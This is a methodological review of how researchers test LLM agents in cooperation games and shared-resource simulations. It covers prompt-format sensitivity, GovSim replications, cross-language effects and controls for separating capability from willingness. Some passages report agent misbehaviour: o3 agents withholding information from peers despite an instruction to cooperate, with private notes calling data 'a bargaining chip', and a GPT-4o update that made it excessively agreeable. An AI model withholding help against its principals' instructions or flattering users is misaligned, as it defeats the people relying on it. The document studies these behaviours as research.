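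Testing one agent at a time doesn't show which layouts matter in a group. Ye and colleagues also had each model play four scripted opponents, such as one that always defects. Switching GPT-5.2 from prose to the table changed its cooperation by an average of 59 points against these opponents, but by only 1 point against its own copy. Switching from prose to the list changed it by 27 points against the scripts and 75 against the copy. They conclude that interaction can amplify or dampen the effect of a layout. However, agents facing a script were told that the opponent followed a fixed, unknown policy, while paired agents were told that the other player was a model with the same prompt framing. This difference alone could change how an agent plays, so a cleaner comparison would describe the opponent the same way in both cases.

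The researchers then kept the prose persona and reworded the game. When the prompt described the two actions as cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person "for personal gain", GPT-5.2's cooperation rose by 19.3 points over the standard wording. The other three models changed by no more than 9 points, and among them only DeepSeek's change, of about 2 points, was statistically significant. Another version wasn't an equivalent rewording because it described defecting as the riskier choice, when a defector always scores at least 1 point and a cooperator can score nothing.

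The agents saw the history of play as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. Changing the format had little effect on GPT-5.2, where the largest difference was 6.2 points, or on Claude and DeepSeek, where it was at most 2.7. The largest difference for Gemini was 13.8 points but was not statistically significant, so it is unclear from these data whether Gemini is robust to this change.

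GPT-5.2's cooperation rate also appears to have differed between the two experiments, though the researchers didn't set out to test this. If the moral wording raised its cooperation by 19.3 points, cooperation under the standard wording can't have exceeded 81%. But in the persona experiment, the same model with the same prose persona and payoffs cooperated 98.2% of the time. The most likely cause is that the experiments introduced the game differently, with one asking for "a reasonable action" and the other telling agents to maximise their total points.

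### Changing the game or only its description

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to a simulation's design from changes to its representation. A design change alters what the researcher simulates, such as the model, the length of the agents' memory, who can interact with whom or the group size. A representation change presents the same set-up differently, through its layout, wording, order of instructions or format of the history. Their taxonomy, TRAILS, lists eight kinds of design choice and five kinds of representation choice.

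They also ask whether each change is relevant to the claim, that is, whether it corresponds to something meaningful in the phenomenon under study. In their second experiment, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation post and reply on a social network for 15 rounds. When the network had few links between like-minded agents, 46% of interactions were within the same camp, compared with 54% when it had somewhat more. Real networks also vary in this way, so the result shows where a claim about echo chambers applies. Using bullet points in a persona corresponds to nothing in real networks, so a claim that depends on it is doubtful.

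Ye and colleagues combine these distinctions in an audit card, a five-step form that ends in one of four verdicts:

- *Robust*: the claim holds under every change tested, and the audit covered enough changes with enough precision.
- *Scope-limited*: the claim holds under only some of the relevant conditions.
- *Implementation-sensitive*: an irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion.
- *Inconclusive*: the audit covered too little or was too imprecise to tell.

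A claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in the prisoner's dilemma is implementation-sensitive, for example.

### An audit of a public goods claim

Suppose a researcher finds that agents give more to a public good when they see each member's contribution instead of only the average. The following audit of that finding uses invented numbers.

1. **State the claim.** In groups of four copies of model A, with 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.6, showing individual contributions raises the average contribution by more than 1 token.
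2. **Choose and classify the changes.** The layout of the instructions and the format of the history are representation choices that are irrelevant to the claim. The multiplier is a relevant design choice. The researcher also tries model B, in the hope of making a broader claim.
3. **Fix the test in advance.** The researcher plans 40 runs per condition and writes down a criterion. The claim holds if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is above 1 token, fails if the whole interval is below 1, and otherwise remains undecided.
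4. **Report the results.** Each row below needs runs with and without individual contributions on display, so the audit takes 400 runs.

| Setting | Increase in contributions (95% interval) | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 (3.0 to 5.0) | Yes |
| Instructions as a list | 3.6 (2.6 to 4.6) | Yes |
| History as sentences | 3.1 (2.0 to 4.2) | Yes |
| Multiplier of 2.4 | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | No |
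| Model B | 1.4 (−0.2 to 3.0) | Undecided |

5. **Set the scope.** For model A, the claim is scope-limited, because it holds at a multiplier of 1.6 but not at 2.4, perhaps because agents already give nearly everything at 2.4. For language models in general, it is inconclusive. If the increase had disappeared when the instructions became a list, the claim would have been implementation-sensitive.

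The criterion in step 3 matters because a change can be statistically significant without threatening the claim. The criterion also has to match the claim. In May, Ye and colleagues judged whether there was an echo chamber by whether most interactions stayed within one camp, and called the claim "scope-limited". In October they called the same kind of claim inconclusive, because their results on how strongly agents clustered didn't show whether there was an echo chamber.

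### GovSim and its reproductions

GovSim simulates a shared resource, and later researchers have tested its findings with new models and new stories. In the original study, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. A full lake can therefore sustain a total catch of 50 tons a month. A group survives if the stock lasts 12 months. Two other stories, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

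Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models and found that only the largest ever kept a resource from collapsing. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of its runs, while most of the smaller models usually failed in the first month. Groups survived longer when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a form of moral reasoning called universalization. The models also did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, even though the mathematics was the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the other two scenarios are harder because agents have to track two quantities instead of one.

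*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing story with eight of the original models, using three runs per set-up. As in the original, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived all 12 months, and the six weaker models collapsed within two. Of four newer models, only DeepSeek-V3 survived. The universalization prompt worked again. With it, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama 3 models lasted the full year, though both Llama 2 models still collapsed in the first month.

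Curvo and colleagues then replaced the fish with trash that housemates have to remove before the house becomes unlivable, a task they describe as mathematically equivalent. Eight of eleven models succeeded in every run, whereas only three of them had sustained the lake. They relate this to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to achieve an equal gain. A simpler explanation is that the models' training data contains a lot of text about sharing household chores. The agents discussed taking turns with the trash, which they never did with fishing. Either way, the small models' failure at the lake doesn't show that they can't manage a shared resource.

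Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, challenge GovSim's claim about model size. They tested recent small open models, and some reached a sustainable outcome, notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The original finding was accurate for the models of early 2024, but small models have since improved, so researchers who build on GovSim should treat the finding as a result about one generation of models.

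Silverio et al. also confirm that the universalization prompt helps, but attribute most of the benefit to the numbers in it. Curvo and colleagues describe the prompt as including a warning that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The program calculates that amount, so the agent no longer has to work out the safe catch. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. The prompt's effect therefore replicated, but the explanation that moral reasoning produces it did not hold up well.

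### Changing the language

Curvo and colleagues also translated the fishing prompts into Japanese and concluded that this made no significant difference. Their results support this conclusion only for survival time. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 instead of 12, and GPT-4o-mini again lasted one. But the average catch per agent over the run fell from 119 tons in English to 86 in Japanese for DeepSeek-V3, and rose from 71 to 87 for GPT-4o. The paper reports no spread for the Japanese results, so it is hard to say whether the language caused these changes.

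*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports a much larger effect of language. Its four preregistered studies comprise 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. The first varied how many agents in a group of ten received alignment instructions (prompt text intended to make them behave safely). Increasing the number of these agents lowered an index of harmful group behaviour by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese, a reversal Fukui calls "alignment backfire".

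The second study covered all 16 languages. The instructions reduced the harmful behaviour in eight, and increased it or had no clear effect in the other eight. The last study used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. The instructions helped in English with every model, but whether they did harm in Japanese depended on the model.

Fukui connects the pattern to culture, particularly how far a society accepts unequal power. Across 16 languages, the correlation between that measure and the results was 0.47 (*p* = 0.064), which is weak support. The Japanese reversal (*p* = 0.038) is also less certain than the English benefit. These results suggest that testing an instruction in English doesn't establish its effect in other languages. In the FAIRGAME experiments, contributions also declined faster in Vietnamese than in English, which is another reason for caution about generalizing from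 English.

A comparison between languages has to separate the effect of the language from that of the translation, because a translator chooses a level of politeness and may make an instruction firmer or softer than the original. Curvo and colleagues used machine translation, which a Japanese speaker partly reviewed. Testing several independent translations into each language would show how much of a difference comes from the translator's choices.

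### Objections to robustness audits

Ye and colleagues argue that LLM simulations need their own routine ways to deal with sensitivity to the researcher's choices. They agree with the objection that every empirical method has this sensitivity. Surveys depend on the wording of questions, for example, and older simulations depend on their starting conditions. But they reply that other fields have developed routine ways to deal with it. The size of the effect supports their argument, since a change of layout that turns 98% cooperation into 23% reverses the conclusion a reader would draw.

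The number of runs needed is a more serious problem. Testing two alternatives for each of the 13 kinds of choice in TRAILS, one at a time, requires 27 settings including the original. At 30 runs per setting, that is 810 runs for a single model, or twice as many if the claim compares two conditions. Testing every combination would require about 1.6 million settings.

Ye and colleagues advise researchers to start with the choices most likely to affect the claimed mechanism rather than test every choice. They also recommend trying several plausible alternatives instead of just two, and testing several model families before making claims about "LLM agents". A tentative hypothesis needs fewer checks than a policy recommendation, and researchers should state what they left untested.

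A design that needs fewer runs varies many choices at random. The researcher could draw 60 combinations of layout, wording and history format, then run both experimental conditions once under each. These 120 runs would show whether the effect usually survives, including when several choices change together, but the researcher couldn't reliably tell from them which choice weakens it.

A third objection is that sensitivity to wording may be a real property of the agent. The prompt is part of the agent's decision rule, so GPT-5.2 with a bulleted persona is a different agent from GPT-5.2 with a prose one. A company that plans to deploy the bulleted version needs to know that it cooperates 23% of the time, and calling that rate an artefact would hide a risk.

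The objection is right about deployed agents, and the audit card can accommodate it because the relevance of a prompt detail depends on the claim. If the claim is about human cooperation, the layout of a persona is irrelevant, so a change in behavior when the layout changes counts against the claim. If the claim is about a product, the layout is one of the product's operating conditions, so the same change limits the claim's scope. But the objection doesn't justify testing a single prompt and reporting how "GPT-5.2 agents" behave.

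### One prompt or an average over many

An average over several prompts may not match the result for any one of them. GPT-5.2's cooperation rates for the three layouts average 73%, but no layout produced a rate near that. The average estimates the cooperation rate for a layout picked at random from the three. A developer who has already chosen a prompt needs the rate for that prompt, measured over many runs.

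An average across prompts is useful when different people will write the prompts, or when a claim is about a model in general. But the average depends on which prompts the researcher includes. Adding a second bulleted version that also produced 23% cooperation would lower it from 73% to 60%. The prompts should therefore be a fair sample of those people will use, and the researcher should report the spread as well as the average.

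More runs can't make up for too few prompts or too few models. If the three layouts were a random sample of possible layouts, the standard error of their average would be about 25 points, however many times the researcher ran each one.

Averaging results from uniform groups also doesn't predict what mixed groups will do. If half of all users write prompts in prose and half write them as lists, half of all random pairs will contain one agent prompted each way. Ye and colleagues gave both agents the same layout, so their results don't cover these pairs. The prose agents might lead the others to cooperate, or stop cooperating themselves after the first defection.

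To compare conditions, the researcher should calculate the difference between them separately for each prompt. Cooperation could range from 20% to 90% across prompts while punishment raises it by ten points in every one. Two tools from social science can show whether an effect has the same sign throughout or depends on a few unusual prompts. A multiverse analysis repeats an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices, and a specification curve plots the resulting estimates in order of size.

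### Models that change under the same name

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Fukui notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o's training in ways that made it excessively agreeable, then quickly reversed the changes. Researchers who used GPT-4o during that period may have tested a noticeably different agent from the one other researchers used a month earlier. In a negotiation, for example, a more agreeable agent might accept worse offers.

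Ye and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to explain a failed replication. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In October, with the same model name, number of runs and parameter values, activity had a significant effect and the longer feed did not. The two experiments used different statistical tests, but that can't fully explain the discrepancy, because the estimated effect of the longer feed on clustering by opinion also fell, from 0.030 to 0.001. The May estimate lies outside October's 95% interval. The model, the code or the network may have changed between the experiments.

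To make changes to the model easier to detect, researchers can request a dated version where the provider offers one, and record the version and date of every run. They can also alternate between conditions, because if they finish all the runs without punishment before starting those with punishment, an update in between will look like an effect of punishment.

A researcher can use a fixed set of test prompts to check cheaply whether the model changed during an experiment. For example, the researcher can send it the same game history 200 times before the experiment and 200 times after, then compare how often it cooperates. Because the replies are independent, this check has an 80% chance of detecting a change in the cooperation rate from 50% to 64% at the 5% significance level, though it can miss changes that appear only in other situations. With an open-weight model, the researcher can keep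 the exact files and rerun the experiment years later, but many models that companies deploy aren't available in this form.

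## Whether agents cannot cooperate or do not choose to

Suppose four agents catch all the fish in a shared lake in every run, however the researcher words the prompt. This reliable result doesn't explain why the agents overfished, and each possible cause has a different remedy.

| Possible cause | What would help |
|---|---|
| The agents misread the rules, for example by assuming that the fish always come back | A clearer description of the rules |
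| They knew the rules but couldn't work out how today's catch affects later ones | A more capable model, more reasoning or a calculator |
| Their replies contained no valid catch, so the program substituted one | A simpler output format or a better parser |
| They expected the others to overfish and saw no point in holding back | Communication or an enforceable agreement |
| They preferred their own catch to the group's | Different instructions, incentives or training |

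Some researchers attribute failures to cooperate mainly to a lack of capability. Small models in GovSim did better once the prompt stated the safe catch, which suggests that they were willing to fish less but couldn't calculate how much less. Other researchers attribute the failures to disposition. For example, OpenAI's early reasoning models free-rode in public goods games they seemed to understand.

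*The Energy Society* has evidence for both explanations. Its five agents, each running on a different small model, spend energy on every token they generate and earn energy by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates to it. In the main experiment, agents told to maximise their own energy never donated. When they were told to maximise the group's total energy, one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations. The models were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the instruction.

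The donors were willing to help but judged poorly what would help. Almost all donations went to the two largest models, which in the competitive condition had earned back only 0.55 and 0.38 units for each unit they spent. Reviving them therefore tended to lower the total that the donors were trying to raise.

### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built an environment in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model start with different pieces of information and work for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. Agents can request, send and submit as much as they like, and they keep a copy of anything they send. The prompt includes an instruction to cooperate and maximise total revenue.

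The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Scripted agents that follow this policy complete an average of 204 tasks, which is the 100% baseline in the table below. To separate whether agents can cooperate from whether they choose to, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time.

| Model | Agents do everything | Program answers all requests | Program makes all requests |
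|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 25.6% | 86.4% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash did well when the program made the requests and badly when it had to make them itself, so it was willing to share but poor at asking. The OpenAI models o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that they could do the work but chose to withhold information.

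The evidence for this is good for o3. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of a task's value, raised its output from 34 tasks to 100. The bonus may also have reminded agents that sending matters, but a prompt that spelled out the best policy raised output only to 63. Also, 39% of o3's written thoughts mentioned withholding or bargaining.

The evidence that o3-mini chooses not to share is much weaker. When it did everything itself, it answered 95% of requests and completed half of the possible tasks. When the program took over making the requests, it completed only 17%. If unwillingness to share were its only problem, relieving it of another job shouldn't have cut its output by two thirds. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it held every piece, down from 95%, and submitting a finished task doesn't involve sharing. Perhaps it couldn't handle the extra requests, since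 each answer must list the exact names and values of the pieces in a strict format. Automating the submissions as well would give a cleaner test of willingness.

GPT-5-mini is also hard to classify. The bonus raised its output by 75%, but the explicit policy raised it by 99%. The paper treats it as unwilling to cooperate in one experiment and as lacking competence in the other.

Even when helping doesn't lower its own payoff, an agent might still have a selfish reason to withhold information, because it needs other agents' information for its own tasks and could ask for something in return. The environment therefore tests whether agents follow an instruction to help the group when the payoffs don't directly reward helping.

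The study found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general capability and its group's output, although the paper's title suggests that capability makes models less cooperative. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so it remains unclear whether more capable models cooperate less.

### Draining a reserve that the agents need later

Agents can also fail to cooperate when cooperation would serve their own goal. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model each manage one electricity user's supply. Each user has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, which leaves a shortfall of 2.75 kWh. The agent can draw this from a shared reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. Anything still missing comes from the grid at high cost. Each agent's goal, set in its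 prompt, is to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts. The agents can't communicate and don't know that the run has 24 rounds.

If the reserve contains *S* and can hold *K* (60 kWh at first), the amount that flows in each day is

*inflow* = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

Inflow peaks at *rK*/4 when the reserve is half full and stops when the reserve is empty. The researchers kept the agents' combined shortfall at 11 kWh and varied only *r*. The last three columns below give the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of half full, over ten runs each.

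| Peak inflow | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The first two rows are controls. The prompt was the same in all four conditions, so the wording alone doesn't make agents drain the reserve. At the lowest inflow, 29 of 30 groups nearly emptied it, and more than 93% of the costly grid power they needed came in the second half of the run. Each agent could have prevented this by cutting its use by about half a kilowatt-hour a night.

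Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also computed what selfish agents would do if they planned ahead. Such agents preserve the reserve if they value each round's service at 95% of the previous round's, but at 90% they deplete it about as badly as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The researchers describe the groups as behaving like impatient optimisers, but acknowledge that limited planning, partial understanding of the inflow or failed coordination could each produce the same pattern.

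The prompt encourages agents to misunderstand how the reserve refills. It describes the reserve as getting "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". That is true only while the reserve is more than half full. Below that level, inflow shrinks as the reserve empties, but an agent that believed the prompt would expect it to grow. The prompt does include a warning that heavy use reduces future capacity, along with the expected inflow for the current round. But agents see no earlier rounds, so they can't notice that inflow is falling.

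Agents may also have expected a short run. Valuing each round at 90% of the one before is mathematically the same as expecting a 10% chance that each round is the last, which gives an average run of ten rounds. At 95%, the average is 20. An agent that expected about ten rounds could have drained the reserve without making a planning mistake.

At the lowest inflow, high reasoning effort improved Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.10 but did not improve GPT's or Grok's. Poor planning is therefore a plausible diagnosis for Gemini, but the other two models need further tests.

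### Why poor planning can look like selfishness

The lake with 40 fish and four agents, each of which can take up to 10, shows how hard it is to separate planning from preferences. In round one, every agent can take 10 without reducing anyone else's catch that round. An agent that cares about the whole group but considers only the current round therefore takes 10, and so does an equally short-sighted selfish agent. Looking ahead doesn't matter in a single round of a public goods game, so only the agent that cares about the group contributes.

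Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, use this kind of comparison between games. They assume that an agent values an action by

*value* = *expected gain this round* + δ × *value of the best later play*

where the gain can include other agents' payoffs, equality and environmental outcomes as well as the agent's own payoff. A δ of 0 means that the agent ignores the future. Their model also allows for occasional one-round planning, repeated choices and random lapses. They estimate all of this together from choices in three social dilemmas.

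The full model predicted new choices better than a version that assumed perfect planning, and a model fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. Abels and colleagues also estimated preferences from 15 standard tests, such as dividing money, but these preferences did not consistently predict play. An evaluator therefore can't determine whether an LLM is disposed to cooperate by giving it a separate test of generosity.

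### Control conditions

A comprehension quiz can detect agents that misread the rules. *Indirect tipping* (2026) includes a useful template, with questions about the rules, timing and current state of a two-player game. Four models answered nearly all the rules questions correctly, but Llama got one about payoffs right only 82% of the time. The models were less accurate, at 68% to 97%, when counting how often a player had chosen an action. An agent that knows the rules and would punish free-riders might still fail to punish one because it miscounted.

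An agent that can answer questions about a game correctly may not use that knowledge when it plays. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this in a game where each of six players starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If contributions total less than 120, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining money with probability *p*. A player keeps 20 if everyone contributes 2 a round, and an average of 40 × (1 − *p*) if nobody contributes, so contributing is better for the group only when *p* is above one half. When asked separately, several models identified the better strategy at each level of risk, yet their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

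When its partners are scripted, an agent can tell what they will do once it has seen enough rounds to recognise the pattern. The evaluator can then compute the agent's best response and compare it with the agent's play. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five partners that always gave nothing, so the group couldn't reach 120, or with five that always gave 4, so it would reach 120 anyway. Contributing helped nobody in either case, but every model sometimes contributed. Early contributions could reflect hope or caution, because the agents didn't know that their partners were scripted. For an agent giving 2 a round, however, the outcome is certain after round six, and two of the five models kept contributing after that, a habit that neither selfishness nor concern for the group can explain.

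Giving agents explicit goals tests whether they can behave differently when asked. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and never gave the player a goal. Replacing the loaded words with neutral ones didn't change the pattern, but adding that only the agent's own cash mattered reduced contributions for most models, so most were able to hold back. If a group drains a reserve under a selfish goal and preserves it under a collective one, it was also able to preserve it under the selfish goal. The collective instruction shouldn't include a safe quantity or a recommended strategy, because the comparison would then test knowledge as well as motivation.

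A solo version of the task removes other agents. In the energy environment, one agent could manage a reserve a quarter of the size, with a quarter of the inflow. If it drained the reserve, the reason could not be distrust of others or indifference to them. It might have misunderstood the inflow, planned badly or cared little about later rounds. If it preserved the reserve, the evaluator could rule out a basic inability to manage one.

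Putting one agent in control of all four users tests whether the model can plan for a group. The agent has to be told to maximise the group's total, since it no longer has a single user to favour. If it succeeds where four separate agents fail, the separate agents fail either because their interests conflict or because they can't predict one another. If it fails even though an agent succeeded when acting alone, the larger planning problem may be too hard for the model.

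Free and reliable communication helps distinguish distrust from conflicting interests. Agents that would conserve if others did can agree to do so, while agents that prefer their own payoff may agree and then break their word. But communication may also improve results because one agent explains the rules to the rest. The evaluator can check this by having the program send the same explanation to agents that can't talk.

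Communication in this control should also not use up agents' resources. In *The Energy Society*, agents recommend actions to one another before choosing, and the tokens use up energy. Without this stage, cooperative agents chose the same job, and so had to split any reward, 21.4 times a run instead of 8.6. But removing the stage also saved energy and kept more agents active, which accounts for part of the increase.

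### Unusable replies

A program that records an unusable reply as "contribute nothing" turns a formatting error into apparent selfishness.

*The Energy Society* reports an average of 3.27 errors per run under the competitive goal and 2.80 under the cooperative one. With five agents and 30 rounds, that is roughly 2% to 3% of turns, depending on how many agents are still active. After an error, the program substitutes a fallback action that the paper doesn't specify. The averages could hide one unreliable model. If one agent made all 3.27 errors and stayed active for all 30 rounds, it would fail on about 11% of its turns.

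Suppose that 10% of replies in a public goods game are unusable, and that these failures are unrelated to what the agent meant to do.

| What the program does with an unusable reply | Recorded rate if agents mean to contribute 80% of the time | Recorded rate if they always mean to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Records no contribution | 72% | 90% |
| Leaves it out of the rate | 80% | 100% |
| Records a contribution | 82% | 100% |

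A model with this failure rate would look up to ten points less cooperative than an equally willing model that never makes errors. The gap is much larger if other agents react to the failures. Suppose four agents all want to contribute in every round, but each stops for good after seeing anyone contribute nothing. The chance of a round with no failures is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and the average recorded cooperation rate over ten rounds is 26%. Recalculating the rate without the unusable replies doesn't correct this, because the later refusals are real choices.

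It's better to ask the agent again, and to report how often each model failed the first time. If the second reply also fails, the evaluator can calculate the results twice, counting the missing actions once as cooperative and once as uncooperative. In the 80% example, this gives a range of 72% to 82%, which doesn't include the effect those actions would have had on other agents.

### What an agent's stated reasons can establish

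Yadav and colleagues required agents to write "private thoughts" with every set of actions, and searched 8,807 of these for certain phrases. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Such a statement shows that an agent described a cooperative task in competitive terms, which gives the evaluator a specific explanation to test. It doesn't prove that this interpretation caused the agent to withhold information, because a model can write a justification for an action it would have taken anyway.

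Phrase counts can also include false matches, since a search for "withhold" finds promises not to withhold anything. The program shows each agent its earlier thoughts, so one early remark about bargaining can lead to many more, and the later ones aren't independent evidence.

The lack of a selfish reason in an agent's written thoughts is weak evidence that it was willing to cooperate. DeepSeek-R1 answered only 52% of requests, but fewer than 3% of its thoughts contained language about withholding or bargaining. It may have missed requests, or withheld information without writing about it.

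Stated reasons are more useful for finding misunderstandings. If an agent in the energy environment wrote that an empty reserve refills fastest, the evaluator could correct the description and rerun the experiment. An evaluator can test motives the same way. If o3 withholds information to gain leverage, it should share more with scripted partners that send everything unconditionally, because it has nothing to bargain for. If it still withholds, the bargaining explanation is probably wrong.

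### From results to a diagnosis

Several causes can operate at once, so an evaluator should check for invalid replies and misunderstandings before inferring motives. The table applies only when there are enough runs to rule out chance.

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis it supports |
|---|---|
| The failure disappears when the program asks again after an unusable reply | Output errors |
| Agents fail the quiz, and a clearer description fixes the result | Misread rules |
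| Agents pass the quiz but fail the solo version, and more reasoning or a calculator helps | Poor planning |
| One agent manages well alone but fails when it controls everyone | Difficulty planning for a group |
| One agent controlling everyone succeeds, separate agents fail, and free communication fixes the result even though it adds no information about the rules | Distrust or failed coordination |
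| Separate agents fail even with free communication, but a collective goal without strategic hints fixes the result | Preference for their own payoff under the original instructions |
| Agents contribute even when it can benefit nobody | A fixed habit of contributing |
| Agents fail the quiz, the solo version and the group task | Lack of capability, with willingness still untested |

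## Which agents should be put together, and in what numbers

An agent's result depends on who else is in its group, so an evaluator has to choose the other members carefully. Researchers disagree about this choice, largely because they have different deployments in mind. A company that runs every agent in its warehouse on one model needs to know how copies of that model work together. A marketplace open to customers of several AI companies will contain a mixture of models. A developer releasing a new agent can't know which partners the agent will meet, so the developer needs to test it with partners it wasn't designed for. And if users switch to whichever assistant earns the most, the population may be very different in a year.

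### Copies of one model

Self-play is the simplest design to run, but its results depend on whether a game rewards agents for making the same choice. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of a model tend to converge on the same action in coordination games and public goods games, which brings their joint payoff closer to the best possible. They do much worse when they need to take different roles, because both reason the same way and nothing indicates which copy should take which role. Numbering the agents can therefore change a self-play result, because it gives them a way to divide the work.

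Self-play also can't show whether an agent is responding sensibly or following a fixed habit. In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, six copies that each contribute 2 units in all ten rounds reach exactly the 120 needed to avoid a disaster, whether they worked out that this was best or always split a target equally. Huynh and colleagues therefore also mixed two models in one group. When a single agent stopped contributing in the last round, a group whose members had each given exactly their fair share ended at 118 and missed the target, while groups that had contributed extra could absorb the shortfall. A model that looks wasteful among its own copies may therefore be the safer partner in a mixed group.

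If self-play scores predicted how mixed teams perform, evaluators could test fewer combinations of agents. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that they do in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in self-play and o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams with one Grok agent and one to four o4-mini agents tended to score in between. But Hanabi players share one score, so none can gain at a partner's expense. In a social dilemma, a mixed team can behave like its least cooperative members. Guo and colleagues' mixed team, for example, stripped its orchard as early as the teams without Claude did.

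### CoopEval: every model against every other

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested mixtures more systematically. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each agent to maximise its own points. The agents played four social dilemmas:

- a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner nothing;
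- a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5 and the lower one wins most of the profit, so each wants to undercut the other;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns;
- a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5.

They then added mechanisms that can give even selfish agents a reason to cooperate. With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again and see the last three rounds. With reputation, each agent gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners. With mediation, agents can let a mediator choose for them according to a public plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegates and defecting otherwise.

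In a contract, agents agree to payments that depend on what each one does. Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma makes any defector pay the other player 2 points. An agent then gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, so even a selfish agent cooperates. The agents propose the contracts and mediators and vote on which to use.

The researchers tested every possible match-up, except with reputation, where partners change every round. They repeated each match-up three times, which they acknowledge is too few to say much about any single one, so they base their conclusions on averages. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

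| Mechanism | Average welfare with equal shares of all six models | Average welfare after simulated evolution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not computed |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not computed |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. The differences between the mechanisms are more surprising, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, fuller reputation records, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation among rational agents. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each mechanism, and the models differed in how well they escaped it. GPT-4o and Qwen, for instance, often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have helped them.

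### What happens when users switch

The first column of results assumes that each model has the same number of users and keeps them. For the second, the researchers let successful models gain users, using a method called replicator dynamics. At each step, a model's share of the population changes by this rule:

*new share* = *old share* × exp(0.1 × *payoff*) / *total*

CoopEval starts with equal shares of the population for all models and updates them 1,000 times. Each update multiplies a model's share by exp(0.1 × *payoff*), where *payoff* is the model's average payoff against the current population. It then divides the result by the sum of these products over all models, so that the shares still add up to 100%.

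For example, suppose two types of agent play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. "Reciprocators" cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move, while "defectors" never cooperate. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, and we weight each round by the chance of reaching it, their average payoffs are as follows.

| | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
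|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator gets | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Defector gets | 1.4 | 1.0 |

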